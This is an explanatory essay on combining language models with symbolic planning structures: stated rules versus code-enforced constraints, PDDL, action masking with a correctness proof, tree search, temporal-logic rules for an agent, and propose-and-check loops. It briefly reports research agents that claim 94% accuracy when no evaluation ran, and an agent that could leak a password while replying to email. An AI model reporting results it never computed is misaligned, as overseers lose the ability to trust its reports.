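# Language models for local judgements, symbolic structures for global constraints

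## Local judgements, global constraints and the terms of the debate

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. People now use these models for tasks whose parts have to fit together, such as itineraries, staff rosters and sequences of machine commands. Many systems for these tasks pair the model with a symbolic structure, meaning an explicit formal object (such as a program, grammar, state machine or set of logical rules) that a computer applies exactly. In some designs, the structure determines in advance which answers are possible, and the model makes only small choices within those limits. Other designs check a whole answer after the model writes it, have the model write a program that finds the answer, or leave everything to the model.

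The case for the first arrangement took shape when language models planned badly, but they have since improved a great deal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that GPT-3.5 solved none of their 360 planning tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of them than the winners of the field's main competition. The case can therefore no longer rest on language models being bad at planning.

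Much of the debate depends on the distinction between local judgements and global constraints. A local judgement is a small decision that needs only limited context, such as picking one hotel from a list or saying whether one statement is true. A global constraint is a condition on the whole answer that no single step can guarantee, such as a total budget.

### What a rule in a prompt does

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution over strings. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, set out the usual form. The model works through a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and the probability of the whole string is a product:

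p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · p(end | x₁ … xₙ)

The network computes each factor with softmax, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, every string of tokens gets some probability, even strings that could not occur in any training text. For example, "the" split into "t" and "he" gets some probability, although the tokeniser always produces a single token for that word.

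A rule in the prompt adds text to the right of the bar in this formula. This changes the probabilities, sometimes greatly, but leaves them all above zero. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked gpt-4o, by now an old model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. When they added "Do not pick 42", the most common answer became 37, at 52%. In another test they asked for option 1 half the time, option 5 half the time, and never the three options between. Over 200 calls the model never produced a forbidden option, but it produced option 1 every time, so it followed the prohibition without following the requested proportions.

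A stated rule, then, is one that exists only as text for the model to read, and it often works. A hard constraint is a rule that the system cannot break, because code removes or blocks the forbidden options. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, illustrate the contrast with restaurants. The instruction "ensure no repeated restaurants" can still fail; a line of code that raises an error whenever a restaurant is already on the used list cannot be bypassed. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) has a good name for enforcement by prompt, "Pretty Please", and advises against it wherever a deterministic mechanism is available. Code can even act inside the model's own output step, by setting the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero, which goes by the name of constrained decoding. (Whether that harms the model's choices among the remaining tokens is a dispute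 of its own.)

The word "hard" also has an older sense in planning, which *U-Define* (2026) follows. In this sense, no solution may violate a hard constraint, whereas violating a soft one makes a solution worse without making it unacceptable. This distinction concerns how much a rule matters to somebody, not how it is enforced. For example, a traveller's budget may be absolute even if it is only stated in a prompt, with nothing to enforce it.

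### States, actions and goals

Planning research has a settled vocabulary for the symbolic side. A state describes how things stand at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. An action's precondition is what must be true before the action is allowed, and its effect is what it changes. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, γ is a function that gives the next state for a state and an action, s₀ is the starting state and G is the set of goal states. Here, "not allowed" means only that γ has no value for that state and action because the action's precondition fails.

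The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 for a planning competition. A description in PDDL has two parts. The domain file lists the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the actions; the task file adds the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. An action for booking one day of a holiday could look like this:

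```
(:action book
  :parameters (?o - option ?d - day)
  :precondition (and (offered ?o ?d)
                     (not (planned ?d))
                     (>= (money-left) (price ?o)))
  :effect (and (chosen ?o ?d)
               (planned ?d)
               (decrease (money-left) (price ?o))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks. The traveller can book an option for a day only if it is offered that day, the day is still free, and the remaining money covers the price. Afterwards the day has a plan and the traveller has less money. A classical planner is a program that takes such a description and searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to the goal, without using a language model.

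### A three-day trip on a budget of 100

Suppose a traveller has 100 to spend over three days. Their favourite outing costs 50 on the first day, 40 on the second and 30 on the third, and each day also has a plainer alternative for 20. Each favourite is sensible on its own, since none costs more than half the budget, but together they cost 120, which is 20 over budget.

With two options a day there are eight possible trips.

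| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total | Within 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 120 | no |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 110 | no |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 | yes |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 90 | yes |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 90 | yes |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 | yes |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 | yes |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | yes |

Whether spending 40 on the second day is all right depends on how much was spent on the first, so it can't be judged from the second day alone. Spending 40 is fine if the first day's spending was 20 and impossible if it was 50.

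What the traveller would enjoy is a matter of judgement. It depends on their tastes, how tired they will be by then and things they mentioned in passing, and no formula settles it. The total can be calculated by an exact procedure. That difference is the reason for dividing the labour, even though a current language model can add three small numbers. Barke and Murali (2026) make the same distinction in *Agents as Software*. A formal rule can express that spending stays within the remaining budget, while a predicate such as "the food is rotten" may need a fallible model to decide it.

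*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instructions that build up over a conversation, provides one measurement of this difference. Programs check the format rules, and language models judge rules about qualities such as tone. A program returns the same verdict on the same text every time. When Xu and colleagues swapped one judging model for another, the tested models' scores moved by 5 to 9 points, although their ranking barely changed.

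An obvious fix is to divide the trip's budget beforehand, 33 for each day, so that each day can be planned separately. But this rules out the favourites on the first two days and leaves only the last two rows of the table. The traveller loses four affordable trips and has at least 30 left unspent.

The same thing happens at full scale. Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, combined an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing system, each of which keeps its own rules. The itinerary's paid attractions draw on the same money as the flights and hotels. If Fₖ is the set of decisions that component k accepts, cₖ(xₖ) what decision xₖ costs, and B the budget, the acceptable combinations are

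{ (x₁, …, x_K) with every xₖ in Fₖ : c₁(x₁) + … + c_K(x_K) ≤ B }

and this set is smaller than the set of all combinations whenever some mixture of individually acceptable decisions overspends. For the trip it is six against eight. On 2,728 requests, running the three components one after another broke a shared limit in 20.7% of the cases that had a budget and a workable plan. Frontier language models in charge of the same components went over the money limit in 15–30% of cases, usually by a little. This is a harder problem than adding 50, 40 and 30, because the prices are uncertain and rise and fall together, and a plan counts as affordable only if it stays within the limit with 90% probability. Giving each component a safety margin of its own, the equivalent of 33 a day, produced a plan for 30% of requests. A single margin on the total produced one for 60%.

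The evidence is less clear on whether language models find global rules harder than local ones when both are merely stated. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models draft documents under rules that applied either to one section or to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 with rules for single sections and 0.71 with rules for the whole text, and no model passed 0.85 on any set of whole-text tasks. The much weaker GPT-5 nano did better with whole-text rules, averaging 0.71 against 0.59 for single sections. Goldstein and colleagues warn that the number of rules per task is not comparable between the two formats. The drop for the strong models is still striking, since the whole-text tasks had far fewer rules.

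### What a system can return, and what it will find

A system's hypothesis space is the set of all answers it can return. A language model that writes freely about the trip has an enormous one, including the trip that costs 120 and itineraries for the wrong city. If a program instead works out the six affordable trips and asks the model to pick one by number, the hypothesis space contains only those six, so the system cannot overspend. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a planner's search space as the legal plans that satisfy the specification, and points out the drawback that a planner cannot return a plan the specification excludes. If somebody enters the budget as 90 by mistake, the planner cannot return the trip that costs exactly 100.

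A method is sound if every answer it returns satisfies the formal rules, including the goal. It is complete if it finds an answer whenever its space contains one. Adding up the cost of all eight trips and returning one that fits the budget is both sound and complete. Another program might go through the days in order, book the favourite whenever the precondition of the `book` action holds and the alternative otherwise, and never revise a booking. It spends 50, then 40, and has 10 left on the third day, when the cheapest option costs 20. If it then returns nothing, it is sound but not complete, because it has missed six trips that would have worked.

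A language model writing out a plan is neither sound nor complete, as Corrêa and colleagues note. They pass each plan to VAL, a standard plan-checking program, and discard the ones that fail. This makes the combined system sound but not complete, because VAL can't supply a valid plan when the model fails to produce one.

### Allowed, finished and good

A plan is valid here if every step is allowed at the moment it is taken. A valid plan can still fail to reach its goal. When the program ran out of money on the third day, both of its bookings had been allowed, but the traveller was left with nothing to do that day.

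A finished plan is also not necessarily a good one. A planner told only to minimise cost would return the trip at 60, which obeys every rule and fills every day but includes none of the outings the traveller wanted. The trips at 100 and 90 in the third and fourth rows each keep two favourites. Arithmetic alone cannot determine which is better, so somebody has to judge which outing the traveller would mind losing more.

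The literature uses these words inconsistently, which matters when comparing percentages. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues call a plan "executable" if every step is allowed and "valid" if it also reaches the goal. Corrêa and colleagues use "valid" the same way. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) uses "soundness" for whether the actions can be executed and "validity" for whether the goal is reached.

The gap between the measures depends on the model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave planning tasks in ordinary English to four older models without built-in reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote plans with only allowed steps in 45% of the solvable tasks, but reached the goal in only 25%. For GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting, the figures were 80% and 77.5%. Most failures in the study involved a forbidden step, and 83% of the successful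 plans were as short as possible. Length is an easy measure of quality, but it is little help in judging a holiday plan.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to what a person wants. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 may accept 3.3 if the meals are much cheaper, but not think to say so. On 88 travel tasks with a simulated user, a planner that followed the original request delivered an acceptable plan 12% of the time. Adding one such trade-off to the specification raised this to 55%. They kept only tasks in which a worthwhile trade-off existed, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. Still, every original request allowed at least one plan the user would have accepted, and the planner mostly failed to deliver one.

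### Three positions

The disagreement is over where the language model belongs. The structure-first position, which Qiu and colleagues put into practice, is that code should fix the permitted steps and their order, and call the model only where judgement is needed. A second position is that the exact part should be kept separate from the model's work: the model either drafts a complete answer, which a verifier (a program that tests answers against formal rules) then checks, or writes a solver, which then finds the answer. The third is that the model should plan by itself, deciding which steps to take and in what order, since the best models now do this about as well as dedicated planners.

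## The case for letting the symbolic structure define the options

Supporters of the structure-first position care mostly about where mistakes can happen and how easily people can find them. Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba give the example of a Java server that has run out of memory. An experienced engineer checks the memory statistics, saves a copy of the memory if the area for long-lived objects is full, and looks for the leak in the copy. A language model alone might also find the leak, but its steps may vary between runs, and saving the memory of a machine busy serving customers can be a serious mistake. If the routine is a program, the steps come in the same order every time, and people can read it before it runs and compare the log with it afterwards.

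*Confining Nondeterminism* (Kim and Ailamaki, 2026) applies an idea from databases to AI agents that do research. Every database has an error-prone component, the query optimiser, which guesses at a fast way to compute an answer. Its errors do little harm because every plan it can choose gives the same answer, so a poor choice only makes the query slower. Research agents have no such protection at present and can report 94% accuracy when no evaluation has run. In Kim and Ailamaki's design, the model may only edit the project's plan. A separate program executes the plan, stores each result with the exact inputs used, and accepts no figure that did not come from an execution. The model may then be wrong "only about what to try next, never about what was computed". The proposal is stricter than most because the executing program never calls the model, but it has no measurements yet.

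None of this requires the model to be predictable. Barke and Murali compare its random sampling to an operating system's scheduler, which switches between tasks in an order that programmers can't foresee. Programmers handle this by limiting what the scheduler may do.

Supporters also hope to save money. If the structure enforces the rules, a small model may be good enough for the remaining choices. They have built such systems in three main ways: as a fixed program that calls the model at certain steps, as a formal description that lists the allowed actions in each state, and as a search that uses the model's probabilities to decide what to try first.

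### A fixed program that calls the model at named steps

The memory diagnosis of Qiu and colleagues shows how the fixed program works:

1. The program reads the server's memory statistics.
2. It compares the share of the long-lived area in use with a threshold of 0.9, and this comparison alone decides which branch comes next.
3. On the branch for a full area, it collects the diagnostic data.
4. It asks the model a narrow question, such as which three objects use the most memory, and requires the answer in a fixed format.
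5. It checks the format before passing the answer on.

The model can still name the wrong objects at step 4, but it cannot skip a step or run a command too early. Someone investigating a bad diagnosis can repeat that one call with the same data. Narrow questions also need less text, and Qiu and colleagues report up to 66.7% fewer tokens in their internal measurements.

*Large Language Model Programs* (Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this design. It used OPT-175B, which was poor at following instructions, to answer questions such as whether the members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests. The program kept track of progress and gave each call to the model only the information that step needed. One part of the program selected relevant paragraphs from a large collection, and another built up the reasoning one sentence at a time.

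Because the steps were separate, Schlag and colleagues could test each one and replace the one that failed. When they asked the model whether a paragraph was relevant to a question, it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They then had the program rank 100 paragraphs by how probable each one made the question, and the top paragraph was the right one 79% of the time. The finished program improved by 6.4% on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

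Schlag and colleagues also acknowledged the main drawback, which is that a fixed program forces the model through one procedure, so somebody has to know the correct one beforehand. That requirement is reasonable for a memory fault but much less so for a robot in a kitchen, where the right sequence depends on what is in the fridge and which doors are open.

### A list of allowed actions for each state

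If nobody can write down the sequence of actions in advance, a program can work out which actions are possible at each moment. It records the current state, lists the possible actions, has the model choose from them, updates the state and repeats.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a forerunner called SayCan for a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". For an instruction i, the language model gave each skill π a probability of being a useful next step, based on the skill's description ℓ. A second function, which they trained on the robot's own attempts, estimated the skill's chance of success c in the current state s. The program then ran the skill with the highest product,

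p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

added it to the prompt, and repeated this until the model chose "done". The robot could not pick a skill that was missing from the list, so the list was a hard constraint. Feasibility, however, was only a weight. If the model strongly favours an impossible skill and the second function overrates it, the impossible skill wins. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, call this kind of guidance soft for that reason. Later systems replaced the estimate with preconditions, which a program can test exactly. The price is that somebody has to write the preconditions, whereas SayCan learned its estimates from experience.

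Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, give the exact version. A state s is a set of facts. Each action a has a set of preconditions pre(a), a set of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a set that it makes false, del(a). The allowed actions are those whose preconditions are all among the current facts:

A(s) = { a : pre(a) ⊆ s }

If p(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to action a, the program sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one:

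q(a | s) = p(a | s) / Σ p(b | s), summing over all b in A(s), if a is in A(s)

q(a | s) = 0 otherwise

After the choice, the program removes the facts that are no longer true and adds the new ones:

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Suppose a robot is holding a cold apple in front of a closed microwave, and its task is to heat the apple and put it on the table. It has three actions. (To keep things short, heating includes putting the apple in and taking it out again.)

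| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | door closed | door open | door closed |
| heat | holding apple, door open | apple hot | – |
| put | holding apple | apple on table | holding apple |

This household also has a rule that the robot never takes food back from the table, so there is no action for picking the apple up again.

Say the model gives `heat` a probability of 0.60, `put` 0.30 and `open` 0.10. The door is closed, so `heat` is forbidden and its probability becomes zero. The other two sum to 0.40, and dividing each by that total gives 0.75 for `put` and 0.25 for `open`.

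In practice, the model writes the name of an action token by token, and the program allows a token only if it can still lead to the name of an allowed action. When an allowed and a forbidden name begin with the same token, the probabilities differ somewhat from those given by the formula, but the forbidden action still has probability zero.

### Why every plan is executable

The guarantee follows by induction. Let s₀ be the starting state, a₁, …, aₙ the plan, and sₖ the program's state after k actions.

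- **Start.** Before the first action the plan is empty, so it contains no forbidden step, and the state is s₀.
- **Step.** Suppose the first k actions were all allowed and led to sₖ. Every action outside A(sₖ) has probability zero, so aₖ₊₁ must be in A(sₖ), which means that its preconditions hold. The program can therefore apply it and move to sₖ₊₁ = γ(sₖ, aₖ₊₁). Now the first k + 1 actions were all allowed.

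The same is then true for a plan of any length. If A(s) is ever empty, the program has to stop, and the plan up to that point is still executable.

The proof doesn't use the model's probabilities, so it also holds for a model that chooses at random. This is why a small model can be enough. In Albinhassan and colleagues' household simulations, a 4-billion-parameter model with allowed-action lists and a search did better than a 27-billion-parameter model that chose its actions directly from camera images. The comparison slightly favors the small model, because its system also had a formal description of what every action does. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues removed the language model from their system, the remaining search still solved most of one set of household tasks.

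The plan will work in a real kitchen only if the action descriptions and the starting state are both correct. An action whose preconditions hold must be possible to carry out and must have exactly the listed effects. If the robot wrongly believes that the microwave is open, it will produce a plan that is executable from the state it believes it is in but fails at the closed door. Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee as relative to what the robot believes.

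In Albinhassan and colleagues' system, a model that can process images first explores the rooms to establish the starting state. Most of the remaining failures arose during this step, for example when a fork blended into the tabletop. A supporter of this approach would count that in its favour, because engineers then know to improve the robot's vision rather than the planner.

### Allowed steps that lead nowhere

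The robot in the example now has a 0.75 probability on `put`. If the program takes the most probable allowed action, the robot puts the cold apple on the table. The only action left is then to open the microwave, and after that there are none, so the apple can never become hot even though every step was allowed.

The model originally gave `heat` the highest probability, 0.60, which was the right idea but one step too early. Ideally that 0.60 would have gone to `open`, which makes heating possible. But renormalising shares it out in proportion to the other actions' probabilities, so three quarters of it went to `put`. Blocking a forbidden action doesn't direct the model towards the action that should come first.

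The usual remedy is to try out sequences in the formal model before the robot moves. Albinhassan and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible sequences and records how well each one turned out. Their search works on tokens, but the idea is easier to see with whole actions. In state s it tries the allowed action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · q(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

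Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of the action from earlier attempts, N(s) is how often the search has visited the state, N(s, a) is how often it has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have worked. The second favours actions to which the model assigns a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. The search rewards a sequence that reaches the goal and penalises any other, with a penalty that grows with the sequence's length and with an estimate of how far it still is from the goal.

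Take c = 1, count one visit to the starting state, and score a success as 1, a dead end as −1 and an untried action as 0. Then `put` has a value of 0.75 and `open` 0.25, so the search tries `put` first and finds the dead end. On the second visit, the values are

put: −1 + 0.75 × 1.41 / 2 ≈ −0.47

open: 0 + 0.25 × 1.41 / 1 ≈ 0.35

and the search turns to `open`, from which `heat` and `put` lead to the goal. The model's bad preference has cost one simulated attempt. In one of the two simulators that Albinhassan and colleagues used, the allowed-action lists or the search alone solved under a third of the tasks, and the two together over 95%.

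If the tree of possibilities is finite and contains a solution, and every allowed action has a probability above zero, the chance of finding the solution approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. Softmax meets the last condition because it never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, which is also why a prompt can't completely rule out a bad answer.

This assumes unlimited time, but Albinhassan and colleagues gave each search 250 seconds. When time runs out, their system returns the best executable plan it has found, even if that plan misses the goal. A fully sound system would have to return nothing in that case.

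Yidou-Weng and colleagues deal with dead ends by looking ahead. They multiply each probability by the chance that the finished plan will satisfy all the rules and the goal:

q′(a | s) ∝ p(a | s) · P(plan succeeds | s, a)

For the apple, the second factor is zero after `put`, so `open` gets all the probability. Calculating this factor exactly would mean adding up every way the model might continue, and there are far too many. The method therefore uses a simpler statistical model that imitates the language model, together with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the actions in order and accepts or rejects the sequence. Errors in the imitation change only the weights of the workable options, and any option without a valid continuation still gets exactly zero.

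The automaton can become very large. For a typical task, a single automaton covering both the spelling of actions and the rules of the household would have had 350 million states, and the calculation would have needed 107 terabytes of memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduced this to 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes by checking spelling token by token and household rules action by action.

The method has limits. A finite automaton can track a budget in whole tens, but it can't do arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities. If no plan can satisfy the rules as written, the system falls back on checking only the format, so the guarantee no longer holds.

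### Programs with open choices

Search can also make the fixed program more flexible. In *Oracular Programming* (Laurent and Platzer, 2025), the programmer writes an ordinary program but leaves some choices to a language model. A separate piece of code, the policy, determines how to explore the possible answers.

For the three-day trip with a budget of 100, the program could ask for one option per day and fail if the total is too high. Without a search, it gets stuck after choosing 50 and 40, like the earlier program that never revised a booking. A depth-first policy goes back to the most recent choice that still has an alternative. It replaces the 40 with 20, and the third day's favourite, at 30, then brings the total to 100. The programmer can later switch to another kind of search, or allow more calls to the model, without changing the budget rule.

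*Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) had already used the same idea for proofs about computer programs. Its search strategies contain a `choose` operator, which passes a list of options to an outside adviser. The strategy calls the adviser, never the reverse, so the expert who writes the strategy has much tighter control over what the search can explore.

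The model can play an even smaller role. *Narcissus* (2026) searches for a program that fits a set of examples. It samples proposals from a language model once, before the search begins, and turns them into scores that take so little compute that the search can use them millions of times. The scores may change the order of the search in any way, but they must leave every rule of the programming language's grammar reachable, so misleading proposals can delay a solution but can't rule it out.

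### Rules about the order of events

A precondition concerns the current state, but many rules are about what has happened before. In Barke and Murali's example, an agent must authenticate a customer before retrieving that customer's order. Linear temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G means "always", X "at the next step", F "at some point" and W "until, if that ever happens".

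*Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette et al., 2026) uses this logic to control an agent called Autogrammar. The agent's task is to learn the grammar of a specialised query language, so that other systems can reject malformed queries. The paper describes the agent as a Kripke structure, which consists of states, permitted transitions between them and labels for what is true in each state. Where the structure permits more than one transition, a language model chooses. The model can propose a grammar, test one on the training examples, add or remove examples, generate new test strings from the documentation, or return a final grammar.

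The temporal rules narrow these choices further. Slightly simplified, four of them are:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G (test(x) → x ∈ C) | Only test a grammar that is among the candidates C |
| G (test(x) → X (¬test(x) W data changed)) | Do not test the same grammar again until the examples have changed |
| G (generate(x) → X G ¬generate(x)) | Generate test strings for a grammar only once |
| G (time ≥ limit → X return) | When the time is up, return a grammar at the next step |

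If the model makes a choice that would break a rule, the program rejects it and prompts the model again. This allows the same steps as setting the probabilities of forbidden choices to zero, but it can waste many calls if the model keeps repeating them. Rejection works because any violation of these rules happens at a particular step. No single step breaks a rule that something must happen "at some point", so a designer has to turn such a rule into a deadline, as in the last row.

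Some guarantees need no temporal rule. None of Autogrammar's actions gives access to the test data, so the agent can't train on it, whatever the model chooses. Listing permitted actions is safer than listing forbidden ones. Barke and Murali describe an agent that may answer an email only if the sender's address accepts replies. That rule would still allow it to read the email, leak a password and then reply. If reading and replying are its only permitted actions, the leak is forbidden too.

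Cheang and colleagues compared four versions of the agent. All four used Claude Opus 4.6 and differed only in their temporal rules. The "Unlimited" version had the fewest rules. "Performance" added rules against repeated work and a 120-minute limit. The other two kept those additions and also blocked either the documentation or the logs of past queries. The agent learned from four fifths of the logged queries, and Cheang and colleagues tested its grammar on the rest.

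| Rules | CloudWatch: precision / recall | Dynatrace: precision / recall | Datadog: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.999 / 0.555 | 1.000 / 0.514 | 0.910 / 0.950 |
| Performance | 0.989 / 0.176 | 1.000 / 0.545 | 0.883 / 1.000 |
| No documentation | 0.988 / 0.584 | 0.975 / 0.644 | 0.768 / 1.000 |
| No query logs | 0.113 / 0.306 | 0.892 / 0.477 | 0.770 / 0.950 |

Precision here appears to mean the share of rejected queries that were invalid, and recall the share of invalid queries that the grammar rejected. About 2.5% of the logged CloudWatch queries were invalid, and an older method whose grammar rejected nearly every query had a precision of 0.025.

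Cheang and colleagues' headline result is that temporal rules made the agent 3.8 times faster without a significant loss of precision. But the unlimited agent averaged 461 minutes on CloudWatch, which is 3.8 times the faster agent's 120-minute limit. The speed-up therefore comes just from the time limit, which could have been enforced without temporal rules. Recall on CloudWatch also fell from 0.555 to 0.176, so the faster agent's grammar missed most of the invalid queries. The limit was not the only cause of this drop, because the version without documentation had the same limit and reached 0.584. Reading the documentation seems to have taken time that the agent could have used better.

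Autogrammar did far better than a simple prompt. When Cheang and colleagues gave the same model the documentation and 40 example queries and asked for a grammar, the grammar's precision was 0.07 for CloudWatch, 0.51 for Dynatrace and 0.12 for Datadog. But Autogrammar's agent could learn from hundreds or thousands of logged queries and revise its work, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. The version with the fewest temporal rules is a better comparison, and it was about as precise as the version with more. The experiment is good evidence that a formal structure can enforce its limits while leaving every open choice to a model, but it gives little reason to think that adding temporal rules improves the grammars.

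The grammars were useful in practice. Six language models wrote CloudWatch queries for ten real tasks, 100 times each, with up to five attempts to satisfy the grammar. The learned grammar significantly raised the share of queries that the service accepted on eight of the ten tasks. It beat Amazon's professionally maintained grammar on one task and matched it on the others. Acceptance only means that a query ran without an error, so an accepted query could still answer the wrong question.

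## The case for checking whole answers, or having the model write the solver

Instead of restricting the model to small choices, a program can guarantee that an answer obeys the rules by checking whole answers and rejecting any that break them. Another way to get this guarantee is to have the model write a solver once, which then handles each problem without the model. Neither approach requires anyone to break the task into small questions for the model first.

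### Propose, check and try again

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out the best-known version of the first approach, which they call LLM-Modulo. It runs in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a complete plan.
2. If a checking program needs the plan in another format, such as a timeline, the model converts it.
3. A group of critics tests the plan. One might be the plan checker VAL, and another might add up the costs.
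4. If every critic responsible for correctness accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

For the three-day trip with a budget of 100, the model might first propose the favourites, which cost 50, 40 and 30. A critic can reject this plan, report that it is 20 over budget, or suggest a cheaper second day. The next proposal, 50, 40 and 20, still costs 110. If the third is 50, 20 and 30, the total is 100 and the system returns that plan. Another language model may comment on taste, such as whether the days are too alike, but it does not decide whether the plan is correct.

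Like any system that discards invalid plans, the loop is sound but not necessarily complete. It returns only plans that satisfy the critics, whatever the model proposes, but it may miss a valid plan if the model doesn't propose one before the system gives up. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest varying the prompts to get more diverse proposals, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will propose a valid plan.

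With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of tasks in Blocksworld, where the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks, and 70% in a delivery domain. GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocksworld tasks in a single attempt. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects, the loop solved only about 10% of tasks. The plans it returned were still correct, but the model rarely proposed one that VAL could accept.

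### Does the loop need a model that can't plan?

Kambhampati and colleagues also claimed that language models cannot plan by themselves. This claim is now out of date, though they had good evidence for it in 2024. On average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked, and the misleading names, which make no difference to a classical planner, reduced GPT-4's success rate to almost zero. They also argued that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be reasoning, because some problems need more time than others. But a model that writes out its reasoning before answering can spend more time on harder problems, and frontier models now rival dedicated planners on standard tasks.

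The soundness argument holds for any P. A better model needs fewer rounds and misses fewer solutions, but it also makes the check less useful. If only one plan in a thousand is wrong, checking is worthwhile only where mistakes are serious or checks take little effort.

The design does depend on a different claim, that the model shouldn't certify its own answers. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, points out that if a person keeps prompting a model until the plan is right, the person has done the checking, perhaps without noticing. In tests on graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse with self-criticism than without it, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. Current models may well be better critics, but the system isn't sound if its only verifier ever accepts a wrong answer.

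A more practical objection is that sound planners already exist. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop on any problem it can handle. They recommend the loop for problems that don't fit one planner's notation. When NASA plans a mission, for example, people and programs each check their own part of the plan, and it goes ahead if none of them finds a problem. Adding a critic to such a group is much easier than adding a new kind of rule to a planner.

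### A solver that the model writes once

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, want the model to finish its work before any particular problem arrives. Earlier systems called a model throughout a search, to list the possible next states or to test whether a state met the goal. This is far too slow. With ten actions per state there are a million six-step sequences, so the designers had to restrict their searches severely, which made them incomplete. None of the work done on one problem carried over to the next.

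If the model writes code instead, a computer can run the code as often as it likes, and engineers can test and repair it. Suppose that preparing the solver costs C, running it on a problem costs s, and asking a model to solve a problem directly costs a. The solver then pays for itself after

n > C / (a − s)

problems, provided that it is cheaper to run than the model.

Katz and colleagues describe three things the model can write: the parts of a search program, a PDDL description for an existing planner, or a policy, which is a program that works out what to do in any problem of a certain kind without searching. The relevant parts of a search program are the successor function, which lists the states that can follow a given state; the goal test, which recognises a finished plan; and the heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. Mistakes in these pieces of code have very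 different consequences.

| What the model writes | What finds the plan | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Successor function and goal test | Standard search | Produce a plan that fails in the real task |
| Heuristic | Standard search | Slow the search down or stop it from finishing |
| PDDL description | Classical planner | Produce a plan that fails in the real task |
| Policy | The policy itself | Produce a plan with forbidden steps or the wrong result |

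The heuristic is the safest thing to delegate to a model, because it affects only the order of the search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had a model write heuristics for eight planning domains. For each domain, they gave the model the PDDL file, two example tasks, sample heuristics for two other domains and a list of common errors, and asked for a heuristic in Python. They sent the request 25 times, tried all the heuristics on training tasks and kept the best one. A greedy search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, then used that heuristic on 90 new tasks per domain without calling the model again.

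In Blocksworld, the best heuristic from DeepSeek R1 was quite simple. It added 1 for every misplaced block, plus 2 for each block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others added 7. This can overestimate the distance to the goal, but every plan the search finds is still valid. Giving a solvable state an infinite value could do more harm, because the search may abandon that state. This is presumably why the list of common errors included an instruction to keep these values finite.

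| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a widely used standard heuristic | Python | 243 |
| Best of six standard heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Best existing learned heuristics | C++ | 371 |
| Heuristics by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

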